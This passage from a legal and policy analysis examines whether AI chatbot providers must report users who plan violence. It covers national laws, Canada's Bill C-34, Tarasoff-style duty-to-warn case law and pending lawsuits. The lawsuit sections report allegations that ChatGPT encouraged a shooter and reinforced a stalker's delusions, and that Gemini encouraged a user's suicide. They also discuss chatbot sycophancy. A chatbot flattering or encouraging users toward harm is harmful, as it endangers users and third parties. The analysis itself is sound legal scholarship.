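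China's reporting duty covers scams and hacking as well as violence, so on paper it has none of the gaps that other countries' laws have. But it applies to any illegal activity, even when nobody is in danger. Chinese law punishes some peaceful political speech, so a provider may have to report a dissident under the same article as a man planning a murder. The wording would be far too broad even in a country with freer speech, because a provider there would have to report a user who asked for help copying a pirated film.

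Germany's duty is much narrower and applies to individuals. Under section 138 of the criminal code, anyone who learns from credible information that someone is planning a listed crime, while there is still time to stop it, must tell the authorities or the person under threat. The list includes murder, kidnapping for ransom, robbery and arson, but not ordinary fraud or hacking. Someone who stays silent can go to prison for up to five years, or up to one year if they were grossly careless. France has a similar offence that covers all crimes in its most serious class. American federal law punishes people who actively conceal a felony, but usually not those who keep quiet about one.

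At an AI provider in Germany, the employee who read the conversation would risk prosecution for failing to report it. A classifier can't commit this offence, so the duty to report may begin only when a human looks at the flag. Perversely, a company with fewer reviewers would then expose fewer people to prosecution. The German code also may well not bind a reviewer in California just because the user lives in Munich.

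An employee can satisfy section 138 by warning the intended victim, and this feature deserves copying. In the Florida case, the warning would have gone to the man's former girlfriend, who could then have stayed away from the gym even if the police had been slow to act.

### Why AI incident laws miss most misuse

Several new laws require AI developers to report incidents, but they were written for larger disasters than the one in Tumbler Ridge.

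California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Only a few kinds of incident count, including theft of a model's weights that results in injury or death, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a "catastrophic risk".

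A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge attack was well below that level. The model must also have contributed in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a chemical or biological weapon or carrying out a crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that talks to a future gunman about guns does neither, so even a much larger shooting would probably not qualify.

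New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on catastrophic harm, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act is somewhat broader. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a single death counts if the AI system directly or indirectly led to it. If a chatbot encouraged a killer, its provider might therefore have to report the death. That report could help the AI Office, which regulates AI models, make the provider fix its model, but it would come too late to protect the victim.

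### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would regulate large social media services and chatbots, with a new Digital Safety Commission to enforce the rules. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls the part of the bill about police a direct response to the shooting.

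Section 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) has the Commission write guidelines on when chatbot companies "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The guidelines would also cover what to send and how. The bill does not require chatbot companies to tell the police about a user.

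Section 58 requires each company to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission. The plan must describe the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and state how many notifications it made, to which forces and in what circumstances. The company must also publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation. The words "if any" weaken the requirement a lot, because a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria and has never notified the police.

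The bill has stricter rules on what the chatbot itself does. Under section 51, when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available. Although section 12 says companies need not proactively search for harmful content, a chatbot can only break off at the right moment if it checks what each user writes, so every regulated chatbot would in practice have to scan for threats.

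Section 52 lets regulations require further measures in these situations. Its wording is broad enough that a future government might try to use it to make companies notify the police. A company could object that Parliament dealt with the subject separately in section 17 and chose guidelines.

The bill exempts private messages on social media but not private conversations with a chatbot. The rules would apply to a man who described a planned attack to ChatGPT, but not if he sent the same words to a friend on Instagram. A decent reason for the difference is that the friend can call the police, whereas the provider may be the only one who ever sees the chat.

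This Commission would write guidance and check companies' plans. Unlike the body of threat assessors that some commentators have suggested, it would not read worrying chats and decide which users the police should visit. Its choice of threshold would still matter a great deal, because "reasonable grounds to suspect" a "risk" could describe a very large number of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. The bill requires the Commission to take privacy and free expression into account, so it could recommend reporting only a small part of these conversations.

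The guidelines would also have to fit Canada's existing privacy law, PIPEDA. Its permission to report crimes requires reasonable grounds to *believe*, which is a higher standard than reasonable grounds to *suspect* a risk. PIPEDA's emergency permission may cover some cases that don't meet the higher standard. Unless Parliament aligns the two laws, a company that followed a loose guideline could lack clear permission to disclose.

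### Objections to the bill, and its progress

Critics disagree about whether the bill does too much or too little. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear obligations and large penalties will push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. It gives the maximum penalty as 3% of global revenue. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* gives it as 20 million Canadian dollars or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The figures may differ because the bill provides for both administrative penalties and fines for offences.

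The argument about incentives is sound, but it proves less than the article suggests, because the penalties apply to breaches of the bill's duties, and following the police guidelines is not one of those duties. GALA also notes that companies would have a defence if they had exercised due diligence. A cautious lawyer might still advise a company to report whenever the guidelines suggest it. The best protection against that is for the guidelines to state plainly which cases *not* to send. Publishing the number of notifications would also help, because it would reveal any sudden jump.

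In CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada says the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on how the details are worked out. The computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants the bill to go further on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Sycophancy is also relevant to violence, because a chatbot that agrees with an angry user may make him more dangerous before anyone has a reason to report him.

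The most useful amendment on notification would be to delete "if any". Every large provider would then have to adopt criteria and show them to the regulator, but Parliament would not force them to send every doubtful case to the police. If the bill's rules covered Anthropic, which has not published a referral threshold, it would have to write one down for Claude's Canadian users.

Parliament has spent most of its time on other issues. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) concentrates on the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s and on the dozens of issues the bill leaves to later regulations. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

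By 5 December the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments succeed. Even if the bill passes quickly, the guidelines could take a long time. Geist quotes a Conservative MP who said the government estimates that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start issuing rules and guidance.

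### American bills

American lawmakers have mostly tried to change what chatbots say to users. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) compares state and federal chatbot legislation as of February 2026. It sorts the core requirements into six groups, including transparency, age checks and harm prevention, but reporting dangerous users to the police is not one of them.

California's proposed PAUSE Act comes closest to addressing the problem. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would require companion chatbots to display a warning and pause after a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. Companies would also have to record these events and, from 2028, report on them every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (BillTrack50, 2026). Officials could use these reports to learn how common violent statements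 are, but the reports would arrive months too late to stop a particular attack.

The federal GUARD Act passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 30 April. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a ban on AI companions for minors and criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm or violence. The office's summary of the bill mentions no duty to report users. The Cooper Davis Act would require reports to the authorities about drug crimes.

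Some campaigners want the law to move in the opposite direction. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislatures, would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Warrants are a good protection when the police come looking for evidence, but when only the provider knows about a threat, the police have no reason to ask for one. A state that adopts the model should make sure it has an exception for emergencies. Without one, such a law might have prevented OpenAI from reporting the Florida analyst's plan.

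### Where the gaps are

Outside China, a provider that discovers a scam, a hacking campaign or an influence operation rarely has to report it. Banks must report suspected fraud, but that duty does not extend to AI providers. Data breach laws generally put the duty to report on the organisation that was attacked, so a provider that saw the hacker write the code can legally stay silent even if the victim does not yet know about the attack.

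It may be wise that the law doesn't require companies to report influence operations. Such a duty would require them to tell governments who was trying to change public opinion, and officials could easily use it against their critics. The case for requiring reports is stronger for hacking, where there is often an identifiable victim who can act on the information.

| Law or bill | Planned violence | Fraud and hacking | Influence operations |
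|---|---|---|---|
| US section 2258A | Only sexual crimes against children | No | No |
| EU DSA, Article 18 | Yes, if the chatbot is a hosting service | Only if someone's life or safety is at risk, as in an attack on a hospital | Only if someone's life or safety is at risk |
| EU terrorist content rule | Only public terrorist content with an imminent threat to life | No | No |
| China, Article 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if illegal |
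| Germany, section 138 | Yes, for crimes on the list | Generally no | Generally no |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Only catastrophic cases | Only catastrophic cases | No |
| EU AI Act | Only after serious harm that the AI system led to | Only after serious harm that the AI system led to | Rarely |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (proposed) | Guidelines, but no duty to notify | No | No |

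## Whether a provider can be sued for failing to warn

A provider that breaks no reporting law can still be sued by the people its user hurt. They would usually sue for negligence, which means proving that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injuries. The duty is often the hardest part to prove. Under the common law (the rules judges have built up case by case), people generally have no duty to control another person or to warn those that person may hurt. If a train passenger overhears a stranger planning a murder and tells nobody, the victim's family could not win damages from her.

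Courts make exceptions, the best known of which is for special relationships, such as those between therapist and patient or prison and prisoner. These can make the therapist or prison responsible for protecting others from the patient or prisoner. A person can also owe a duty if their own conduct made the harm more likely, or if they took on the job of protecting people and did it carelessly. Plaintiffs suing AI providers can try all three arguments.

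### The Tarasoff case

The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*. Tobriner (1976), writing for the majority of California's Supreme Court, set out the facts as the victim's parents alleged them. In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on 27 October, about two months after telling the psychologist he would.

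The court held that, if all this was true, the parents could sue the therapists. When a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

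The therapists objected that nobody can predict violence reliably and that treatment depends on confidentiality. Tobriner accepted that therapists make mistakes and required only the skill ordinary in their profession. He thought the lives that warnings might save justified some unnecessary warnings. On confidentiality, he wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins."

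Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the violence. He would not have held a therapist liable for failing to see a danger that colleagues might have seen. Justice Clark dissented, joined by one other judge. He expected patients to avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, and therapists to commit more patients to protect themselves, so the duty might lead to more violence.

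The court also held that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had been told about the danger and had held Poddar in custody, but they had no special relationship with him or with her. This part of the case helps AI companies because it means that knowing about a threat does not by itself create a duty to warn.

### How the duty narrowed and spread

The California Supreme Court soon limited the duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn because the threat was not aimed at an identifiable victim and warning a whole neighbourhood would do little good.

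In 1985 the legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. The statute moved the law much closer to Mosk's position, because therapists are no longer liable for missing a danger that nobody stated explicitly.

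Other states adopted a range of rules. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that have no such rule. *The Tarasoff Rule* lists six states with neither a statute nor a court decision on this duty. Such counts vary because laws change and researchers classify ambiguous ones differently.

The outcome of a case can depend on the state. *The Tarasoff Duty to Warn*, a guide for healthcare providers, contrasts Washington, where the duty extends to any foreseeable victim, with Texas, where therapists have no common-law duty. In the Washington case, from 2016, a psychiatrist's patient killed a former girlfriend and her son. He had never told the psychiatrist that he meant to harm them, but the court let the claim proceed. In the Texas case, from 1999, a patient had talked about killing his stepfather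 and later did, and the family lost its suit.

Plaintiffs seldom win even where the duty exists. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* examined 70 appeals in Tarasoff-type cases from 1985 to 2006 and found only six verdicts for plaintiffs. Appeals are an unusual sample, since many strong claims settle and many weak ones never reach appeal. The study also found that laws requiring a warning seemed to protect clinicians best, while laws that merely permitted one may have increased their liability. A likely reason is that a mandatory law specifies what a therapist must do, while a permissive one leaves a jury to decide whether the therapist did enough. AI providers might therefore be safer from liability under a clear legal duty than they are now, when they can choose whether to warn.

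### Applying the test to an AI provider

California's courts decide such cases in two stages. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must first show a special relationship or another recognised exception. If the plaintiff does, judges then weigh factors such as how foreseeable the harm was and how burdensome it would be to prevent, but these factors can only limit the duty. An AI provider could therefore win at the first stage even if the harm was easy to foresee.

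A therapist usually treats a patient in person and may be able to have him committed to hospital, while OpenAI can close a user's account. Some people use ChatGPT much as they would a therapist, and the company consults mental-health experts on difficult cases, so plaintiffs have some basis for comparing the two. Courts have also recognized new special relationships. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that a university has one with its students during class activities, in a case where one student had stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory. But the court relied on students' dependence on the university and its control over the classroom. Most victims of violent users have no connection with the provider, so plaintiffs would have to rely on the provider's relationship with the user.

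Proof of what a provider knew will depend heavily on its records. If a reviewer has read a conversation and written down that the user seems dangerous, the provider can hardly deny knowing what was in it. It is less clear what a provider "should have known" when software flagged a conversation that nobody opened. Tarasoff held therapists to the standards of their profession, but reviewers of AI conversations have no licensing body or agreed standard of care. A court would have to find a standard elsewhere, perhaps in the practices of other large providers or the provider's own written procedures.

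Some victims are easy to identify. The Florida analyst who told ChatGPT about his plans described a particular woman. The messages OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 reportedly described gun violence over several days. If they named no person or place, *Thompson* would be a serious obstacle for the Tumbler Ridge families under California law. A user who names a school falls between these two cases. It is practical to warn one school but not a whole town, so courts would have good reason to treat the school's pupils and staff as identifiable.

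A provider also has to show that it responded reasonably. OpenAI might say that it did so by banning the account. A ban is a reasonable response to someone who needs the model to do harm, but it does not warn a person whom the user can harm without the model, just as ending Poddar's treatment would not have warned Tarasoff. But a court probably could not expect a provider to do everything that California expects of a therapist. If the Stored Communications Act covers chats, it allows the provider to tell the police about an emergency but not to show the messages to the victim. In that case, it should be sufficient to tell the police promptly and give them enough information to act on.

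Finally, the plaintiffs must prove causation, which ordinarily means showing that the harm would probably not have happened if the provider had acted properly. If a call to the police would have had a 30% chance of preventing an attack, it would clearly have been worth making, but the victims would usually lose because the attack would more likely than not have happened anyway. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI can argue that the police already knew about the shooter's illness and the guns, so one more report would have changed nothing. The families can reply that the violent messages were the information the police were missing.

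### What happened when people sued websites

Before chatbots, victims brought similar claims against websites and social networks. These companies had an extra defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) concerned Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men used it to find women, lured them to fake auditions, and drugged and raped them. According to the complaint, the site's owner had known about the men for months before they attacked the plaintiff, but had warned nobody. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that section 230 did not protect the company, because it could have warned users without removing or checking anything that anyone had posted. When the case returned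 to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the company had no special relationship with the plaintiff or her attackers.

The same appeals court, however, rejected a failure-to-warn claim in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). A man had found a heroin dealer through a discussion site and died because the drug contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site's recommendations and email alerts had steered him towards the dealer. The court held that section 230 barred most of her claims. It also held that the company owed her son no duty to warn, because the site's features worked the same way whatever the subject and did not themselves create the danger.

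*Godwin v. Facebook* (2020) is the closest case to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. A man in Cleveland announced on Facebook that he was going to kill people, and shortly after shot a stranger, Robert Godwin. Godwin's daughter argued that Facebook analysed its users' data so closely that it must have known about the danger. An Ohio appeals court upheld the dismissal of her suit because Facebook had no special relationship with the killer and no power to control what he did.

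| Case | Did section 230 block the warning claim? | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Internet Brands* | No | No special relationship |
| *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* | It blocked most of the mother's other claims | The site's neutral features created no duty |
| *Godwin v. Facebook* | The absence of a duty was enough to end the case | No special relationship or control |

Section 230 may matter less for AI companies. A private chat isn't published to anybody, so a claim that OpenAI should have phoned the police doesn't obviously treat the company as a publisher. OpenAI could respond that Internet Brands learned of the rapists from outside its site, whereas a chatbot provider learns of threats by monitoring what its users write, and a court might consider that difference important. Section 230 is less likely to protect a company from claims about what its chatbot said, since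 the company's own software wrote the answers. But even without section 230, all three plaintiffs would have lost because the defendants owed them no duty.

The plaintiffs against OpenAI have two facts that Godwin's daughter lacked. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees had read the messages and discussed contacting the police, so the plaintiffs don't have to infer the company's knowledge from its general ability to analyse data. ChatGPT also answers its users, and if its answers encouraged violence, the company did more than carry somebody else's message. The case would then fall under the exception for people whose own conduct increases a danger, and the plaintiffs would not need to show a special relationship.

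### Whether a promise creates a duty

A company that had no duty to protect people can take on that duty by starting to protect them. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, applies this rule to anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. They are liable for doing it carelessly if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, if they have taken over somebody else's duty to the victim, or if the harm happened because people relied on them.

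OpenAI monitors for violence, sends worrying cases to specialists and has publicly committed to referring imminent and credible threats. That looks like an undertaking, but the conditions for liability are hard to meet. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to alert the police left the people of Tumbler Ridge in no more danger than if it had never monitored users. It had not taken over the police's job. Nobody in the town could have relied on OpenAI to warn them, because nobody there knew it was reading the messages.

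Reliance is easier to show when a company deals directly with the person in danger. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but they stayed up. The Ninth Circuit held that section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in a task it had taken on, but let her pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise she relied on. If a stalking victim reports a user to OpenAI and is told the company will deal with him, she might reasonably put off changing her locks or going to court. A claim based on that assurance would be much stronger than one based on a general statement about safety on OpenAI's website.

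OpenAI has also made more definite commitments since the shooting, including a promise to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. If the company ignored a similar case now, officials could argue that they had relied on those promises when deciding what else to do. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to write that they "may" contact the police instead of that they "will". Courts could reduce this incentive to be vague by holding a company liable for breaking specific promises to particular people, but not for honest mistakes in applying its published criteria.

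### The pending lawsuits

Plaintiffs are now testing these arguments in several courts. As of 7 December 2026, no ruling had been reported in the suits described here on whether an AI company owed anyone a duty to warn. Most of the complaints' allegations about the conversations remain unproven.

The Tumbler Ridge litigation is the largest. A first suit was under way by 11 March, when the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet responded to it. Others followed in April, including one on behalf of 12-year-old Maya Gebala, which alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal sued, alleging that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities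 (Claims Journal, 2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 claims.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in the same month (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Its complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Proving this would help the province show that OpenAI knew of the danger and was careless, but it would still have to establish that OpenAI owed a duty. The Government of British Columbia (2026) says OpenAI saw "explicit, flagged threats". OpenAI says it found no credible and imminent planning, so a court may have to read the messages and decide how explicit they were.

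OpenAI's first response, in September, was to file dozens of motions arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because the witnesses, records and relevant public institutions are there (quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is reasonable, though the people who decided not to call the police worked for a company based in California. The choice of court also affects how much the plaintiffs could recover, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Canadian law would not make it much easier to establish a duty. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), Canada's Supreme Court held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to people whom a drunken guest injured while driving home.

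On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, saying that it had no duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI argued the law does not treat it like a psychotherapist who hears a patient threaten an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures may help against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her. They help less against the claim that OpenAI failed to warn, because the families can ask how it could have thought that someone its product refused so often needed no further attention. But a refusal by the model doesn't mean that an employee knew about it, and the figures don't show how many of the refused prompts were about violence or came before the ban.

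The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, which is harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's supporters from their platforms. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and merely staying silent about a user falls well short of that.

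A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, and her case raises the question of what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If no employee saw the conversations beforehand, she would need a court to hold that OpenAI ought to have found them. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which the widow argues cannot excuse the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence concerns what ChatGPT told the gunman more than OpenAI's failure to tell anyone about him.

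The victim is most clearly identifiable in a San Francisco stalking case, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The complaint alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone known to be likely to misuse it. Negligent entrustment fits Doe's facts well because it depends on what OpenAI knew when it supplied the product and does not require a therapist's relationship with the user. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the complaint also argues that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety when it designed GPT-4o, and that the model therefore reinforced delusions about particular people.

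Doe says OpenAI deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after an automated flag, then restored it after a human review (eWEEK, *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*). She then reported him to OpenAI, which she says called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing to restrict him (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Police arrested him in January, and the four felony charges against him include assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats. If her allegations are true, OpenAI knew the victim's name, had a person review the account and received a direct warning, and it could have given her some protection just by leaving the account closed.

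In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed on 4 March 2026, the person who died was the user, Jonathan Gavalas. His father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew him into a romantic attachment and encouraged him to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. The importance of the flags depends on what they meant and whether any employee saw them. If no employee did, the flags would support a claim that Google should have known, but would not show that anyone there actually knew.

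| Suit | Identifiable victim beforehand? | Had employees reviewed the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Disputed, and depends on the messages | Yes, OpenAI has confirmed it |
| Florida State University | Not clear | OpenAI says it could not have known of the plan |
| *Doe* | Yes, she says she reported him herself | Yes, according to the complaint |
| *Gavalas* | The user himself | Unclear, as the complaint relies on 38 flags |

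### The case for a narrow duty

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should adapt Tarasoff to AI companies. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) proposes a duty to warn that begins only once an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The duty could at first apply only to the most serious and credible threats.

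She argues on moral grounds that someone who has special knowledge of a serious danger, and could reduce it by making a call, should make it. She also sees a practical advantage in suing for negligence. Lawyers now argue at length over whether a chatbot is a product and whether its design is defective, which may require proof of how a very complicated model works. A court could instead focus on what people at the company knew and what they did about it, using emails and reviewers' notes that a jury can understand much more easily than a neural network.

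Lior's argument about confidentiality is less convincing. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional duty to the patient. AI companies have weaker obligations, so Lior concludes that requiring them to disclose is easier to justify. But Congress's failure to pass a general privacy law does not mean users have agreed that their secrets matter less. Many tell a chatbot things they would tell a therapist if they could afford one. The law also restricts disclosure more than her argument suggests, given the possible limits in the Stored Communications Act and the stricter rules in Europe.

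She acknowledges several difficulties. Reviewers are not clinicians, and even clinicians predict violence badly. With so many users, there could be many false alarms, as in the invented base-rate example. Many violent conversations also have no identifiable target, so it may be unclear whom the provider should protect. Limiting the duty to reviewed cases reduces the first two problems without removing them, because fear of lawsuits could still lead to defensive reporting. A court could counter this by judging whether the review was careful rather than whether the decision turned out to be wrong.

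Of Lior's own examples, Tumbler Ridge meets her trigger because software flagged the account and people reviewed it, but *Gavalas* might not. She suggests that 38 flags could be enough to support a duty, but under a rule that requires human review, they would not support one if nobody at Google had looked at them. Unless the rule covers some flags that a company ignored, Gavalas's father may have no claim under it.

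Even so, the narrow duty is a sensible starting point for cases like *Doe*, where the company has reviewed the account and knows who is in danger. The burden on the company would be small. Courts should be more hesitant to impose a duty when a threat has no identifiable target, because the provider may have no one to tell but the police, and there are many more possible referrals.

### The incentive not to look

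If reading a conversation creates liability, a company can protect itself by not reading it. In the invented example of 500 million users, software flagged 45 real attackers and strict reviewers referred 36 of them. Under a duty that begins with human review, the company could be sued over each of the nine the reviewers dismissed. If it had employed no reviewers, it would have faced no liability under this rule, but all 45 attackers would have gone unreported, leaving other people in more danger.

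Lior recognises this problem and expects courts to reject wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance. The doctrine covers blatant cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that switched off its violence classifier after a lawyer warned about liability might well meet that test. But a provider can usually give a better reason for looking less. It may offer zero data retention because hospitals ask for it, or have too few reviewers because it spent the money elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators at one time did not search for psychological distress, and it would be hard to prove that the company was trying to stay ignorant.

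Another reply comes from fiduciary law, which governs people who must act in someone else's interest, such as trustees. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they hold. A fiduciary usually can't excuse carelessness by saying he never looked, so a provider with these duties might have to know when its product was harming a user. This argument works well for Gavalas, who was a user, but much less well for the victims of a violent user, because the provider would owe its duties to the attacker, and loyalty and confidentiality would favor keeping his secrets.

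Company law imposes a different kind of duty to know. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for hearing about food safety. Directors of an AI company could face a similar claim if they made no effort to learn about serious threats from users. But directors owe this duty to the company, and shareholders enforce it, so it would encourage boards to ask about threats but would not entitle victims to compensation.

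Courts could also remove the advantage of ignorance by holding providers liable for what they should have known. In the example, a company with no reviewers could then face claims over all 45 flagged attackers, so it would have a reason to hire reviewers. It might also scan more conversations and refer more doubtful cases than it should. A more moderate rule would require a provider to review serious flags from its own software within a reasonable time, but not to search for every possible threat. Someone would still have to define "serious", and a company could set its classifier to flag less. But a jury can more easily judge whether a company ignored a queue of urgent alerts than whether it should have built a better classifier.

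Large providers have their own reasons to monitor, so liability is unlikely to make them stop altogether. It is more likely to affect how long they keep conversations, how many flags a person reviews and what reviewers write down. These changes are harder for outsiders to see.

### Whether duties to warn save lives

At least one serious empirical study has tested Justice Clark's prediction that a duty to warn could lead to more violence. States adopted different laws at different times, so the economist Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), could compare how homicide rates changed in states that introduced a duty with how they changed over the same period in states that did not. His model allowed for lasting differences between states and for national changes from year to year. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%.

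In a state with 400 homicides a year, a 5 percent increase would mean about 20 more deaths. Edwards suggests that patients may hide violent thoughts or avoid treatment, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. A therapist who doesn't hear about a plan can't treat the patient or warn the victim.

The estimated 5% rise in killings is surprisingly large. If a tenth of all killings are by people whom a therapist could otherwise have helped, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise the total that much. That is possible, but it is a big effect for a law that many patients have probably never heard of.

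States also did not adopt these laws at random. American homicide rates changed sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of the crack cocaine trade, and the changes differed from state to state. If states that adopted a duty were already heading for more violence than the others, the model's estimate could include violence that the law did not cause. More recent work in statistics has shown that this kind of comparison can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effects change over the years. Researchers also disagree about which states have a mandatory duty, so some comparisons may put a state in the wrong group. The study is a good reason to doubt that a duty to warn necessarily saves lives, but it is weak evidence for any particular estimate of the duty's effect.

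The result may not carry over to chatbots. Therapy is meant to make patients less dangerous, while talking to a chatbot may calm one user and encourage another. Providers already scan conversations and refer some users voluntarily, so a legal duty would change less for users than Tarasoff changed for patients. But a chatbot user who fears the police can switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, while a patient who gives up on therapy may have nowhere else to talk.

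## What bank reporting of suspicious activity shows

Since 1996, American banks have had to send the government suspicious activity reports, or SARs, about their own customers. The duty resembles the one some people want for AI providers, because a private company watches its customers, decides which of them may be criminals and tells the authorities without telling the customer. Critics of a duty on AI companies worry about defensive reporting. Banks face the same risk, and there are three decades of evidence on how serious it is for them.

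### One payment, from alert to report

Section 5318(g) of title 31 of the U.S. Code (reproduced by OpenJurist) lets the Treasury require financial institutions to report suspicious transactions. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a regulation published in the eCFR, sets out the details for banks. The reports go to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

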